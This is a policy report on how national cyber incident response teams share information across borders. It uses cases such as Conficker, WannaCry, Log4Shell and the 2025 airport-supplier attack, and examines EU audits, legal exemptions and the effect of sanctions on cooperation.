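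The EU and the Netherlands see the directory as a supplement for states that have no existing contact with each other. On that view, low traffic between close partners would not mean the directory had failed. But neither the number of members nor the ping tests show whether states without existing contacts use it in real emergencies. South Africa encouraged states to share success stories of help they had received through the directory. Argentina said the directory's success depends on whether states come to trust it enough to use it when they need it, as well as on regular tests.

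Dominioni reports that during the negotiations some governments objected to giving it a platform for sharing information in real time or a way of settling disputes. Several states suggested a separate confidence-building measure on cooperation between response teams, but it is not among the eight that states adopted, all of which are voluntary.

The directory now belongs to a permanent UN forum, the Global Mechanism, which takes every decision by consensus, so one government can block a change that all the others want, such as a standard form. The forum's expert groups meet for the first time on 7–11 December 2026, according to the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026).

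### Choosing a channel

A single case may need all of these channels. If the malicious software in team A's case came through a flaw in a router, team A would probably call a trusted counterpart first, under a memorandum if they have one, because it would not want to tell a whole region about an unpatched flaw. It could explain how it found the flaw and get a second opinion the same evening.

Once defenders have something they can safely search for, a regional network can share it with neighbouring countries and find help for those with few analysts. If a server is in a country where team A knows nobody, team A can find a contact in the UN directory. A request sent that way should contain only what the recipient needs to act, because team A cannot judge who else will read it. A public advisory can come last, when the agencies signing it no longer mind the attackers seeing their findings.

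This works less well for the recipients. Vanuatu told the July meeting that the UN directory, a separate round-the-clock network under the UN's new cybercrime convention, regional arrangements and direct links between response teams often all lead to "the same handful of officials". It asked for clear guidance on which channel to use for what, and some certainty about what happens when somebody uses it, rather than for another channel.

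## How did cross-border sharing perform in real emergencies?

Four emergencies between 2008 and 2025 give some idea of how these channels work under pressure. They aren't a representative sample, because each became well known for the damage it did or threatened, and few people hear of an attack that two national teams stop with a phone call. Software companies, volunteers and luck also affected the outcomes, so the teams' contribution is hard to isolate.

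### Conficker, 2008–2010

Conficker was a worm that spread between Windows computers and linked them into a botnet, a network of infected machines that the worm's unknown author could control. Every day, each machine generated a list of 250 domain names and tried to contact them for instructions. Defenders had to block all 250 because the author needed to register only one to give orders to millions of computers.

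A volunteer group of companies, researchers and domain registries took on this job. Most of the dates below come from The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 October 2008 | Microsoft releases a patch for the Windows flaw |
| 21 November 2008 | Conficker appears |
| 28 January 2009 | Shadowserver sets up a mailing list for people fighting the worm |
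| 3–4 February | Researchers, registries and the FBI meet in Atlanta and organise the blocking |
| Late February | A new version appears that will generate 50,000 names a day from 1 April, under more than 100 domain endings |
| Mid-March | US-CERT, then the American national team, joins the mailing list |
| 1 April | The new version starts looking for instructions and finds none |
| 7 April | The author releases an update that spreads directly from one infected machine to another |

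Researchers analysed the worm to work out which domain names it would try each day, and sent lists to the registries that manage domain endings such as .com and .cn. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names worldwide, waived its fees and helped find contacts in more than 100 countries. The group directed the blocked names to sinkholes and stored the logs at Georgia Tech, a university that competing companies accepted as neutral. China's registry agreed to block its names soon after a public holiday ended. But China kept its own sinkhole data, and attempts to exchange data with the United States caused friction.

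Response teams seem to have played a small part in the response to Conficker. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) recounts that the CERT Coordination Center asked one registry operator for help early on. US-CERT joined the mailing list about six weeks after it started, although some American officials already knew of the work through personal contacts. Members told The Rendon Group that they sent information to the US government and got almost nothing back unless they knew someone there. National teams elsewhere may have done more than these American accounts record.

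Some members also discovered that officials had copied their research into classified briefings without naming them. When the source isn't named, someone who reads the same analysis in two briefings may think that one confirms the other.

Finding the right person abroad was difficult too. Piscitello, who worked for ICANN, writes that some of its contact details for registries were wrong and that some people it reached had no authority to act. Some registries wanted a court order before they blocked anything, and even a one-day delay could let the malware's author in.

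By late March the mailing list had at least 300 people, and some worried that the worm's author was reading it. The group split into smaller lists for different tasks. It still had to give information to people nobody had vetted because, as several members said, it couldn't control who got infected.

All but one of the 15 members interviewed for the study thought the group had at least partly succeeded in slowing the worm and preventing a major attack. However, they were judging their own work, and they also reviewed the study's draft. The group missed two domain names in March, which let the worm's author upgrade more machines. Blocking names could not stop the April update, which installed a program that frightened people into paying for fake antivirus software. Nobody knows why the author did nothing worse. The blocking may have made a bigger attack too difficult, the publicity may have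 made it too risky, or the author may never have planned one.

The evidence is stronger on cleaning up the infected machines, which several members called a complete failure. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, used the sinkhole logs to estimate how quickly infections fell in 62 countries. After six years, nearly a million machines were still infected. Some countries had set up national centres that helped internet providers warn customers and remove infections, but Asghari and colleagues found that the centres had no visible effect. Differences in technological development and the use of unlicensed software explained much of the variation between countries.

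The comparison may be a little unfair to the centres. Germany's centre opened only in 2010, after much of the country's work on Conficker was done, and providers may have neglected a botnet that no longer seemed dangerous. Finland has had consistently low infection rates, and its national team, telecoms regulator and main providers have worked together to warn customers since 2005. But in most countries, knowing the addresses of the infected machines was not enough to get them cleaned.

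### WannaCry, May 2017

WannaCry was a program that encrypted files and demanded a ransom. It began spreading on 12 May 2017 and within days had hit about 190,000 computers in more than 150 countries, according to ENISA's *WannaCry Ransomware* (2017). Car plants in Britain, France, Romania and Slovenia reported that it had affected their production lines.

In response to WannaCry, ENISA set up a task force and, with several member states, used the EU's joint procedures for the first time in a real attack. The Council of the EU's *Cybersecurity* (2017), a note the European Commission sent to ministers on 31 May, describes WannaCry as the first incident about which member states exchanged information through the CSIRTs network. But it credits an individual researcher with limiting the attack's impact.

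The researcher, Marcus Hutchins, had noticed that WannaCry tried to contact a domain name that nobody owned. He registered the name on the first afternoon to see how far the program had spread. Any copy of WannaCry that got a response from that domain shut itself down before encrypting anything. Hutchins hadn't known this when he registered the name, so the outcome was lucky. Computers that had installed a patch Microsoft released two months earlier were also safe.

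It is hard to say what the CSIRTs network added. The only accounts of its work during the attack come from ENISA, its secretariat, and the Commission, which was using the attack to urge governments to put the first NIS Directive into national law. Neither describes what the teams sent one another or names a country that acted on it. The teams may well have helped one another find victims and check advice, but the public evidence shows only that they could start working together at short notice, which was some progress for a network in its first months.

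WannaCry did prompt the EU to fill a gap in cooperation between police forces. After that attack and NotPetya, which also spread around the world in 2017, the Council of the EU adopted an emergency protocol for law enforcement, according to ENISA's *CyLEEx19*.

### Log4Shell, December 2021

Log4j is free software that records what other programs do, and developers have built it into thousands of products. Log4Shell was a flaw that let an attacker take over a computer by getting Log4j to record a specially written line of text. The main account of the response is the *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel that the US government set up to learn from serious incidents.

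News of the flaw stayed fairly private for about two weeks. On 24 November 2021, an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported it to the Apache Software Foundation, the non-profit that supports Log4j. Its volunteers worked on a fix in public, as open-source developers usually do, and posted a trial version on 6 December. Three days later, a Chinese security company used the social network WeChat to publish a demonstration of an attack, with some details hidden. The company may have worked out the flaw from the trial version, though the Cyber Safety Review Board could not confirm this. Apache rushed out the finished patch on 10 December.

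Attackers moved just as quickly. Within five days of the disclosure, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts a second to exploit the flaw. Many of the people the Board interviewed first heard about Log4Shell on social media, especially Twitter, where researchers were posting signs of attack and ways to block them. The German and American national agencies published warnings soon after, on the day of the patch, and the Swiss government's team followed two days later.

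The teams were more useful for finding out which products contained Log4j, a problem that Twitter couldn't solve. Apache had no list of its users, and many organisations did not know which of their own products were affected. On 13 December CISA opened a public list of affected products, with critical help from the Dutch national cyber centre and an independent researcher, Kevin Beaumont. Many other researchers then added to it. This is the clearest example in the four cases of a national team helping a foreign one produce something that defenders everywhere could use.

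Companies in CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership with industry, also gave the agency 17 analyses days before publishing them. Some companies shared material that they never published. On 22 December the Five Eyes countries issued a joint advisory with technical details and advice. By then Apache had already released two more versions of Log4j to fix further flaws, so anyone who had waited for the advisory would have been highly vulnerable.

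Most defenders received so many alerts, often repeating one another, that they struggled to tell which to trust. One US government department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks.

Attackers exploited the flaw less than many experts had expected. The evidence doesn't show whether the response was the reason, because the Cyber Safety Review Board found no authoritative data on exploitation and many organisations did not record it. Successful attacks may have gone unnoticed, or attackers may have preferred easier methods. The Board spoke to or received information from dozens of organisations, so its evidence is broader than that on Conficker. However, most of them were American, and CISA's director commissioned the review, which relies partly on CISA's account of its own work. Israel's cyber agency was also describing its own work when it attributed its quick recovery from successful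 attacks to having the right people and resources in place.

### The airport supplier, September 2025

On 19 September 2025, an attack on the American company Collins Aerospace disrupted at least seven major European airports. The airports used the company's Muse software, which lets airlines share check-in desks and boarding gates. They included Berlin, Dublin and Brussels, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Rechnungshof* (2026), an article on EU auditors' criticism of the bloc's defences.

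Collins at first reported only a "cyber-related disruption", and ENISA later confirmed that it was ransomware. According to *2025 Cyber Activity Balance* (Rottinger, Bendiek and Hemmelskamp, 2026), a criminal group called Everest said it had broken into Collins on 10 September and taken data on 1.5 million passengers, but denied using ransomware. Reporting by ENISA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre suggests that a second group may have been inside the company's systems at the same time.

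If Everest gave the true date, there were nine days in which a warning might have helped. Airports could have prepared to check passengers in by hand, and Collins could have looked for other intruders. But Collins may not have known about the break-in, and the date comes from a criminal group, which is a poor source.

Every affected airport knew the software had failed without hearing it from a foreign team. The airports then needed to know whether the attack could spread to their own computers and when the software would work again. National teams could help with the first question by comparing what each airport had found, but only Collins could answer the second. ENISA's confirmation at least gave other users of the software a reliable account of what kind of attack it was. There is little public evidence of what else the teams told one another or whether it shortened any delays, so it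 is unclear how well they cooperated.

### Rehearsing the next one: Cyber Europe 2026

Nine months later, ENISA ran an exercise built around a similar problem. Cyber Europe 2026 took place on 10 and 11 June and involved more than 5,000 people from national cyber agencies, EU bodies, companies and public organisations, including some from outside the EU. More than 100 experts helped ENISA prepare it.

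In the scenario, attackers compromised port logistics and ships' navigation systems and stopped cargo and cross-border trains. Ransomware hit transport authorities and ticket offices, and sensitive information about passengers and emergencies leaked, according to Digital Watch's *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises* (2026). The exercise focused on rail and shipping because, according to ENISA's *Cyber Europe 2026* (2026), both sectors combine old industrial equipment with modern systems, depend heavily on outside suppliers and are less prepared than their importance warrants.

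Participants had to investigate the attacks and get the relevant information to the right people, from technicians up to political leaders. The exercise tested the revised Cyber Blueprint and, for the first time in a Cyber Europe exercise, the EU Cybersecurity Reserve. Participants had to follow ENISA's real procedure for requesting help from the companies in the Reserve. ENISA said it would analyse the findings in after-action reports, so the published accounts don't cover how well participants did.

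In the Cyber Europe 2016 exercise, participants had to use their existing procedures and agreements, and some discovered that they had none for the situation they faced. ENISA concluded that this had prevented a full picture of events across the EU, according to The Register's *So. A cross-Europe cyberwar simulation. Of ransomware* (2017).

Exercises are a poor test of willingness to share because the incidents are invented, so a team loses nothing by disclosing them and no company's share price falls. Participants also know the date in advance, so they can put their best people on duty. An exercise can test the Reserve's request procedure, but not whether its companies would have enough staff if ten countries asked for help in the same week. Organisers also script the attack, and they would have been unlikely to include a researcher stopping it by accident.

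### Which information moved quickly?

In these emergencies, information spread fastest when it was the same for everyone and sharing it carried little risk for the sender. Lists of Conficker's domain names, analyses of malicious software, patches and advice on blocking attacks all crossed borders within hours or days. Senders didn't have to name a victim, and recipients could often check the information themselves. Much of it reached people through companies, mailing lists and social media, and the national teams mostly confirmed, sorted and repeated it.

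Details about particular organisations, such as who had been attacked, how the intruders got in and how much damage they did, emerged more slowly or never became public. The teams may have exchanged such details privately during WannaCry and the airport attack. But even the Cyber Safety Review Board, which could examine classified material, could not establish how often attackers had used Log4Shell. Government-held information also reached the private sector slowly, at least during Conficker.

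Some of the most useful information came slowly because nobody had it yet. Even teams that fully trusted each other couldn't have shared a list of the products containing Log4j on the first day, because manufacturers were still checking their products. Building that list together was probably more useful than issuing another round of warnings.

Faster sharing would not have prevented most of the harm from the two worms, because the patches were public before either appeared. One security company estimated that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the Conficker patch in January 2009. The owners of those computers needed someone to persuade them to install the patch, or to install it for them.

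## Why do national teams still withhold information?

In the emergencies above, details about particular victims emerged slowly or not at all, partly because teams had not yet learned them. But teams also withhold information they have, and they rarely say so. The available evidence comes from audits, interviews and laws, and is more useful for explaining why teams withhold information than for measuring how much they withhold.

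### What the EU's auditors found

On 21 September 2026 the European Court of Auditors, which checks how the EU spends its money and whether the spending achieves anything, published a special report, *Detecting and responding to cybersecurity incidents*. The auditors judged the EU's measures only "partially effective", according to RTP's *Falhas na partilha de informação dificultam resposta da UE a ciberataques* (2026). *EU Auditors Warn Information-Sharing Gaps Are Hindering Cyber Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that they saw some benefit from the EU's €1.4 billion cybersecurity budget but thought that sharing too little information was undermining it.

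The CSIRTs network and EU-CyCLONe, the network of crisis managers, were found to cooperate less well because they lacked formally defined roles. The Cyber Blueprint of 2025 describes who should do what, but it is only a recommendation. A technical team that suspects an incident is escalating must still judge when to involve the crisis managers. If it tells them too early, officials in 27 capitals may start asking questions that the analysts can't yet answer.

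The auditors also blamed governments that had been slow to write NIS2 into national law. In a country without the new rules, many companies do not yet have to report incidents to the national team, so the team has less information to share. Teams in other countries cannot tell whether it has nothing to send or is withholding information.

The cross-border alert system was also behind schedule. Two of its hubs, ATHENA and ENSOC, had not begun operating because of procurement delays. The system lacked cooperation agreements, a common classification system and technical standards. Until the partners settle those terms, a national monitoring centre can't be sure what will happen to the data it shares.

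Teams have a good reason to hold back. Muncaster reports that when the auditors checked, nobody was vetting the organisations that received EU cybersecurity money. The auditors saw a "risk of intrusion or influence" by states outside the EU, and warned that sensitive information could end up with foreign authorities. FIRST, which has no public authority, sends a sponsor to look at a new team before admitting it. A national team might reasonably expect at least as much care from a system before giving it data on live attacks.

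The auditors also found duplicated work. The European Commission has run its own cyber-situation centre since 2022, with help from outside contractors, and ENISA also monitors threats. This overlap wastes money and may repeat a problem from the Conficker response, when the same analysis in two briefings could look like independent confirmation.

Member states have to do most of the work of fixing this and should exchange more information, according to Nieuws.nl's *Rekenkamer* (2026). The Commission's plan relies heavily on a stronger ENISA. Bendiek and colleagues point out that the plan implicitly assumes better operational machinery can close most coordination gaps. Such machinery may help with late hubs and unclear roles, but it is less likely to persuade a government to share something it has decided to keep secret, because a better platform does not change the government's reasons for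 secrecy.

### The national-security exemption

Much withholding is legal. Under the Treaty on European Union, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state, as the European Court of Auditors (2023) noted in an opinion on what became the Cyber Solidarity Act. NIS2 applies this principle.

| What the exemption covers | What it means for an incident |
|---|---|
| Public bodies that work mainly in national security, public security, defence or law enforcement | NIS2 does not apply to them, so a police force under attack has no duty under the directive to report |
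| Other organisations that work in those fields, or that serve only such public bodies | The state may release them from the duty to report incidents affecting that work |
| Information whose disclosure would harm a state's essential interests in national security, public security or defence | The state need not supply it, whoever the victim is |

The exemption for information matters most to foreign teams because it can apply to an ordinary hospital or railway. The hospital must still report to its national team by the usual deadlines, but if the intruders turn out to be spies whom the country's intelligence service is watching, the state may withhold that detail from other countries.

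Suppose intruders break into a ministry in country A through a mail server that ministries in country B also use. Team A knows the address the intruders came from, the name of the ministry, the date of the break-in and how its analysts noticed it. If it sent team B only the address, team B could search its own records but would not know whether the attackers were targeting diplomats or stealing credit card numbers, or how urgent the problem was.

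Country A might have several reasons to leave the rest out. If the attackers learn that someone has spotted them, they may change their methods. An ally may have supplied the first clue in confidence, and intelligence services normally need the ally's consent before passing it on. The foreign ministry may also be deciding whether to accuse another government and not want the news to leak first.

Intelligence agencies often protect their sources and methods by writing a version of the report that leaves them out, which they release to people who aren't allowed to see the original. A defender can then block an attack without learning how the agency discovered it. However, the recipient cannot check the reasoning and has to decide how far to trust a bare list of addresses. FIRST's code of ethics asks teams to supply evidence or explain why they can't, but sometimes their only explanation is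 that they aren't able to share it.

EU law puts some limit on claims of this kind. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Austria, which had cited its security interests to justify giving one company the contract to print passports without inviting other bids. The court held that a state must show that it needs to depart from EU rules to protect those interests. The Commission could challenge Austria's contract because it wasn't secret. But NIS2 doesn't require a state to disclose that it is withholding a report, so the Commission may not know there is anything to challenge.

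The exemption therefore depends largely on governments' self-restraint. A government can use it to protect a real investigation, or to avoid admitting that a ministry ignored a security update for two years. Other governments cannot easily tell which reason applies. The auditors urged closer cooperation that respects these powers, according to Qué!'s *El Tribunal de Cuentas Europeo insta a reforzar la cooperación europea* (2026).

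### Trust, self-interest and procedure

National teams withhold many incident reports that are neither protected by law nor connected to intelligence work. Dominioni and Hinkel's 2025 study for UNIDIR, which drew on interviews and surveys with 12 national teams and three international bodies, identifies three obstacles to cooperation: lack of trust, self-interest and procedure.

Trust becomes harder in a large group. The EU's network has 39 teams, so a report from one team to the rest has 38 recipients. If each has an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99³⁸, or about 32%. The 1% is invented, but with any realistic figure, a team may consider each recipient quite reliable and still find it risky to send the report to all of them. Labels such as TLP:RED help only if recipients obey them. Some distrust is also political, and a government may refuse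 to share with whole countries, whatever their teams are like.

Even a team that trusts all the others may withhold information out of self-interest. If team A warns the rest of the network about a new kind of attack, 38 other teams and their constituents benefit, but team A's analysts spend an evening writing the report while their own victims wait, and its constituents may be embarrassed. Each team would prefer to read the others' reports without sending any, but if they all did that, there would be no reports to read. A team may also keep a discovery to itself because it expects to trade it for something later, or because its government would like the credit.

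Slow approval is probably the easiest obstacle to fix. An analyst may need permission from the victim, then a lawyer, then the head of the team and perhaps a ministry. Even if they all agree, the report may go out four days late, after the attackers have moved to another server, and be of little use to the team that receives it.

These obstacles need different remedies. Courses and joint exercises can build trust but don't shorten an approval chain. A standing agreement can give the night-duty analyst permission in advance, but it doesn't make the head of the team want to share. Feedback is probably the most promising remedy for self-interest. If team B tells team A that the warning uncovered 15 more victims and sends back a new server address, team A has gained something from sharing and can show its own government what the work achieved.

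Dominioni and Hinkel's evidence is good for identifying obstacles but much weaker for ranking them. The 12 teams they interviewed are about 8% of the 145 national teams on their list. Teams that agree to discuss cooperation with a UN institute are probably more cooperative than average, or at least more comfortable talking to outsiders. They may also find it easier to tell a researcher that trust is lacking than to admit that they withheld a report because it was useful to them. Interviews with 12 teams can't show whether procedure or distrust blocks more reports, even if the difference is tenfold.

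Still, the national teams come from very different countries, and the three international bodies could give an outside view of how teams behave. The audit, which used a different approach in a much more integrated region, also found problems with information exchange and unclear procedures. Because the two sources agree, the obstacles are less likely to be limited to one group of countries.

### What the gaps do to the numbers

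Withheld and missing reports also distort statistics. In February 2026, Otmar Lendl of CERT.at argued that national differences in thresholds and NIS2 timing made ENISA's combined totals unfit for decision-making. Other figures from the past two years show how large such differences can be.

ENISA's yearly threat report is separate from the totals that Lendl criticised. The latest edition analyses 8,257 incidents from 2025, according to Muncaster. *Cyber resilience before accession* (2026), a brief from the EU's security think tank, EUISS, gives ENISA's count for July 2024 to June 2025 as 4,875. Both periods include the first half of 2025, so if ENISA counted that half the same way each time, it counted 3,382 more incidents in the second half of 2025 than in the second half of 2024. If the earlier year's incidents were spread evenly, the half-yearly count rose from about 2,440 to about 5,820.

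Attacks may really have more than doubled, but ENISA's count would also rise if it searched more sources or if states that used to share little began to contribute. The totals alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

Estonia's cyber authority recorded 804 incidents with an impact in February 2026, which was below its average for the previous six months, according to RIA's *Situation in cyberspace* (2026). At that rate, a country of about 1.4 million people would record more than 9,600 a year, well above ENISA's figure for the whole EU. The gap exists because Estonia counts different things, not because it is attacked more than the rest of Europe combined. Its monthly bulletin even covers trouble signing in to the tax office's website.

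Financial companies have to report major computer failures as well as attacks. They reported 3,383 major incidents in 2025, of which about 10%, or roughly 340, concerned cybersecurity, according to Solutions Magazine's *Of the 3,383 incidents recorded in 2025, cybersecurity accounted for only 10%* (2026). In ENISA's threat report, 6% of the 8,257 incidents, or about 495, were in finance and banking. A minister who wanted to know how often criminals attack Europe's banks could use either figure, and both could be correct, because ENISA includes minor incidents and the financial supervisors do not.

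If newspapers rank countries by recorded incidents, they can discourage honest reporting, because the country with the most thorough team will look the least safe. A government that cares about its ranking has a reason to set a high reporting threshold or to leave borderline cases out of its reports to ENISA.

The most useful details are the ones most often missing. Muncaster reports that ENISA had identified how the attackers got in for only 5% of intrusion-related incidents. Of those, 60% began with the exploitation of a vulnerability. This group is small and probably unusual, so the 60% figure may not hold for other incidents, though it may still be a strong argument for installing patches. Victims may be more likely to discover how attackers got in when the attackers used a well-known flaw that leaves clear traces than when an employee gave away a password. Some victims never find out,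 and others know but don't say. Claims about causes can be badly wrong if the incidents with known causes differ from the rest, while a few missing reports have less effect on a count of incidents.

### Sharing abroad depends on protection at home

A national team can't pass on what companies never told it. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Muncaster that Europe should learn from CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing, a service that sends indicators of compromise between computers in real time. The service relies on an American law that took Congress years to pass and has already lapsed at least twice.

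That law is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which has the same initials as the agency but predates it. Before the law, a company that shared the traces of an attack faced several risks. Customers might sue over their data, and competition authorities might object to rivals exchanging information. A journalist might obtain the company's report from the government under a freedom-of-information law, and a regulator might use it to open a case.

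The 2015 Act deals with each of these fears. It protects companies from lawsuits over indicators and defensive measures they share under the Act's rules, and lets competitors exchange them without breaking competition law. It also exempts them from freedom-of-information requests and generally stops regulators from using them to take action against a company's lawful activities. In return, a company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. Sharing is voluntary, unlike reporting under NIS2, and the legal protection is broader than under NIS2.

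The Act protects companies that share with the US government or with other companies, but its definitions exclude foreign powers. An American company that sends indicators straight to a foreign government's response team therefore can't rely on that protection. It is safer to give them to CISA, which can pass them to partners abroad without naming the company. How much a foreign team receives from American companies therefore depends partly on how well this domestic scheme is working.

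In 2024 the inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security, the agency's parent department, found that the number of indicators shared through the automated service had fallen by more than 90% between 2020 and 2022. An important reason was that one large contributor had stopped sending them because of security concerns. That contributor was another federal agency, so the Act's legal protection for companies could not address its concerns.

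Congress let the Act expire as scheduled on 30 September 2025, just before a government shutdown. Its protections continued to cover only information that companies had already shared. Companies could still share under other laws and private contracts, but their lawyers had to consider cases that the Act had made routine. Such review is slow for information like a server address, which may be useless within days.

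The law that ended the shutdown on 12 November 2025 revived the Act until 30 January 2026. The Act then lapsed for a few days before another spending law in early February extended it to 30 September 2026. Protection for anything companies have shared since then depends on a further extension. Short renewals are a problem because a company deciding whether to connect its systems to a government feed has to plan more than a few months ahead. Any effect on sharing would be hard to measure, since nobody outside a company can count the warnings it decided not to send. If companies did share less, a European team that receives American indicators through CISA would see only that fewer were arriving, and might assume there had been fewer attacks that month.

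## What happens to sharing when governments are in conflict?

When two governments are hostile, one may order its teams to stop dealing with the other's, or its sanctions may have the same effect. Many responders think governments should leave them out of their conflicts. Digital Watch's *CSIRTs* (2023) reports that Serge Droz, a Swiss responder who has chaired FIRST, compares responders to firefighters, who don't stop to argue about whose house is burning.

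### What the UN norm covers

In 2015 a group of government experts at the UN agreed on 11 voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. Under norm (k), quoted in Digital Watch's *UN Cyber Norm K*, a state should not harm the information systems of another state's authorised emergency response teams, or knowingly support anyone who does. It also should not use its own teams for malicious activity abroad.

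A response team's protection from attack depends on the team not attacking others, much as army medics lose their protection if they join the fighting. If a government used its response team to break into foreign networks, other governments would have a reason to attack the team, and foreign analysts would not want to open files from it.

In 2021 another UN expert group explained how states could put the norm into practice. According to Digital Watch's summary, governments should avoid politicising the teams or pushing them into work that compromises their independence. They could also declare publicly that they will not use the teams for attacks, and state in a policy or law how a team's job differs from that of the rest of government. Droz (2022) says in the keynote speech *Global Incident Response* that much of the UN's wording on response teams came from FIRST, which had a chance to explain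 during the negotiations how its members work.

Norm (k) covers only "authorized" teams, so a private company's team may have no protection. It also doesn't require any team to answer another. A government can forbid its companies to send anything to a foreign team without breaking the norm, because the ban makes that team's work harder but doesn't harm its information systems.

The UN experts separately recommended that states "support and facilitate" cooperation among national teams, in a passage quoted by Morgus and colleagues. Sanctions can make such cooperation impossible. Skierka and colleagues also warned in 2015 that efforts to build confidence between officials should not undermine the confidence that technical teams already had in one another.

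### Sanctions in the DigiNotar case

European and American teams responding to the 2011 break-in at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate company, left out Iran, where most of the victims were. Droz blames sanctions, because most Western teams would have risked legal trouble by talking to Iranians.

Droz also thinks the attacker was probably the Iranian state, trying to read its citizens' email. If he is right, a call to an official team in Tehran might have tipped off the people responsible. The case therefore supports both sides of the argument about sanctions. When he told the story at a UN meeting, he upset the Iranians by suggesting that their government was behind the attack, and the Americans by blaming their sanctions.

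### Huawei, 2019

On 16 May 2019 the US government added Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, and 68 of its foreign affiliates to the Entity List. Suppliers need a licence to provide the foreign organisations on this list with certain American goods, software and technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2019), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs the list, said it had reasonable cause to believe that Huawei had acted against American national security or foreign policy interests.

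FIRST, an American non-profit, suspended Huawei that September. It said that, after taking legal advice, it had to do so to comply with changing export rules. FierceTelecom's *Cybersecurity global forum FIRST suspends Huawei* reports that Huawei lost access to the special interest groups where members discuss threats, and to an automated platform for sharing information about malware.

FIRST's discussions are private, which makes members willing to talk but also contributes to the legal risk. US export rules generally don't apply to information that anyone can obtain, such as a published advisory, but they can apply to technical information shared within a closed group.

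Soon after listing Huawei, the US government issued a temporary general licence that, among other things, let people tell the company about flaws in its own products if this was part of research to keep existing networks secure. In August 2020 the government made that permission permanent. But FIRST's members discuss attacks on everyone's products, so the exemption covered only a small part of what Huawei had lost.

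FIRST said it regretted the suspension, called it temporary and promised to work with Huawei and the US government to resolve the problem. It did not defend the suspension as good for security. According to TechNode (2019), FIRST also asked governments to let responders cooperate despite sanctions. TechNode warned that the suspension could put many of Huawei's users at risk. Those users included telecoms companies in countries that had no dispute with China.

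### Russia and Belarus, 2022

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Four days later, Trusted Introducer, TF-CSIRT's directory of European response teams, recorded the suspension of RU-CERT, a Russian team accredited since 2005. The entry gives no reason. Trusted Introducer also suspends teams that fail to confirm their details, but the date makes the war a much more likely explanation.

FIRST suspended its Russian and Belarusian members in late March. One was the industrial security team of Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. The team had joined only in 2020 (Kaspersky, 2020). CovertAction Magazine, an American publication that strongly supports Russia's position in the dispute, names eight suspended Russian teams, citing the Russian press. They include RU-CERT, the central bank's team and the teams of several security companies. The list does not include the national coordination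 centre run by the FSB, Russia's domestic security service.

Droz said that sanctions had forced FIRST to suspend the teams, and he thought the result made no sense. He argued that governments should exempt incident response from sanctions, as they do medical supplies. Governments imposed the sanctions to cut off money for Russia's war, and sharing a copy of a virus that has infected a Russian hospital seems unlikely to help fund it. But the sanctions also restricted exchanges of technology, and lawyers told responders that malicious software counts as technology. Droz said that, read literally, such rules would require an export licence to send a sample to a friend abroad.

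The Russian side objected more strongly. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *Kaspersky’s statement on the FIRST membership suspension* (2022) called for impartial cooperation between experts of all countries and said FIRST had brought the principle of trust into question. CovertAction Magazine complained that FIRST had acted without a UN vote and had left Russian businesses without timely information on foreign threats. The second complaint probably exaggerates the damage, because several of the suspended teams belonged to companies with their own products and researchers. The magazine also says that Russian and Belarusian companies with offices in the United States or Europe were not suspended, and takes this as evidence that the West wanted control over them. But it would also fit FIRST's legal explanation, since a company's location can affect how sanctions apply to it.

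The teams' current status is unclear. TF-CSIRT's entry for RU-CERT shows its accreditation as suspended, but lists it as a full member of FIRST since 2002 without mentioning its suspension from FIRST. In July 2026, Ransomware.live's *CSIRTs / CERTs in Russian Federation*, a directory compiled by outsiders, still gave FIRST as its source for the same eight teams. This is weak evidence that any of them has returned, because a suspended member could remain on such a list for years.

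Some contact with Russia continued. Dominioni and Hinkel included Russia's national team in their 2025 study, and Russia has contacts in the UN directory but complains that some governments ignore its requests. A suspended team can still email a colleague abroad, but the colleague has to consider the same sanctions without help from FIRST's lawyers. There is no public count of the warnings sent across the border before and after March 2022, so nobody outside the teams can say how much sharing the suspensions stopped.

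### What became of the 2013 US–Russian arrangement?

Nine years before the invasion, the United States and Russia had tried to set up three direct channels for use in such periods of tension. Presidents Obama and Putin announced them on 17 June 2013.

| Channel | Purpose |
|---|---|
| US-CERT and its Russian counterpart | Regular exchange of technical information about malicious software and other threats that seemed to come from the other country |
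| The two countries' Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which date from 1987 | Formal questions and notices about serious cyber incidents |
| A telephone line between the White House and Russia's Security Council | Direct talks between senior officials in a crisis |

The exchange between response teams was the most useful of the three channels for everyday defence. If US-CERT saw an attack from a server in Moscow, it could ask its counterpart to investigate without first deciding whether the Russian government was involved. The other two channels were for cases where one government might mistake the other's intentions.

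The arrangement was less than a year old when Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. The United States then suspended the work of the joint presidential commission, which included the working group that was supposed to oversee the arrangement. Neither government published figures on what the response teams had exchanged, so it is unclear whether they ever shared much through their channel.

The crisis channels lasted longer. In October 2016 the Obama administration used the link between the nuclear centres to warn Russia about interfering in the American election. The two governments began new talks on cybercrime after their presidents met in June 2021, but in April 2022 a senior Russian official said Washington had closed that channel too.

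This history suggests that a crisis line can survive a breakdown in relations more easily than routine exchange can. A government can leave a line unused for two years and then send one message, but analysts who exchange technical reports need approval to continue and some reason to believe what they receive.

### China's 48-hour rule

Governments can also affect sharing by controlling what their companies may tell foreigners. Since 1 September 2021, China has required makers of digital products to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it, fix it promptly, and tell users what to do. Researchers and others who find flaws generally may not publish the details before a fix is available.

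The rule also bars people from giving details of an unpublished flaw to foreign organisations or individuals, other than the product's maker. A researcher in Shanghai who finds a flaw in a German router can therefore tell the German manufacturer, but not Germany's national response team. If the manufacturer ignores the report, the researcher can't ask that team to press the manufacturer.

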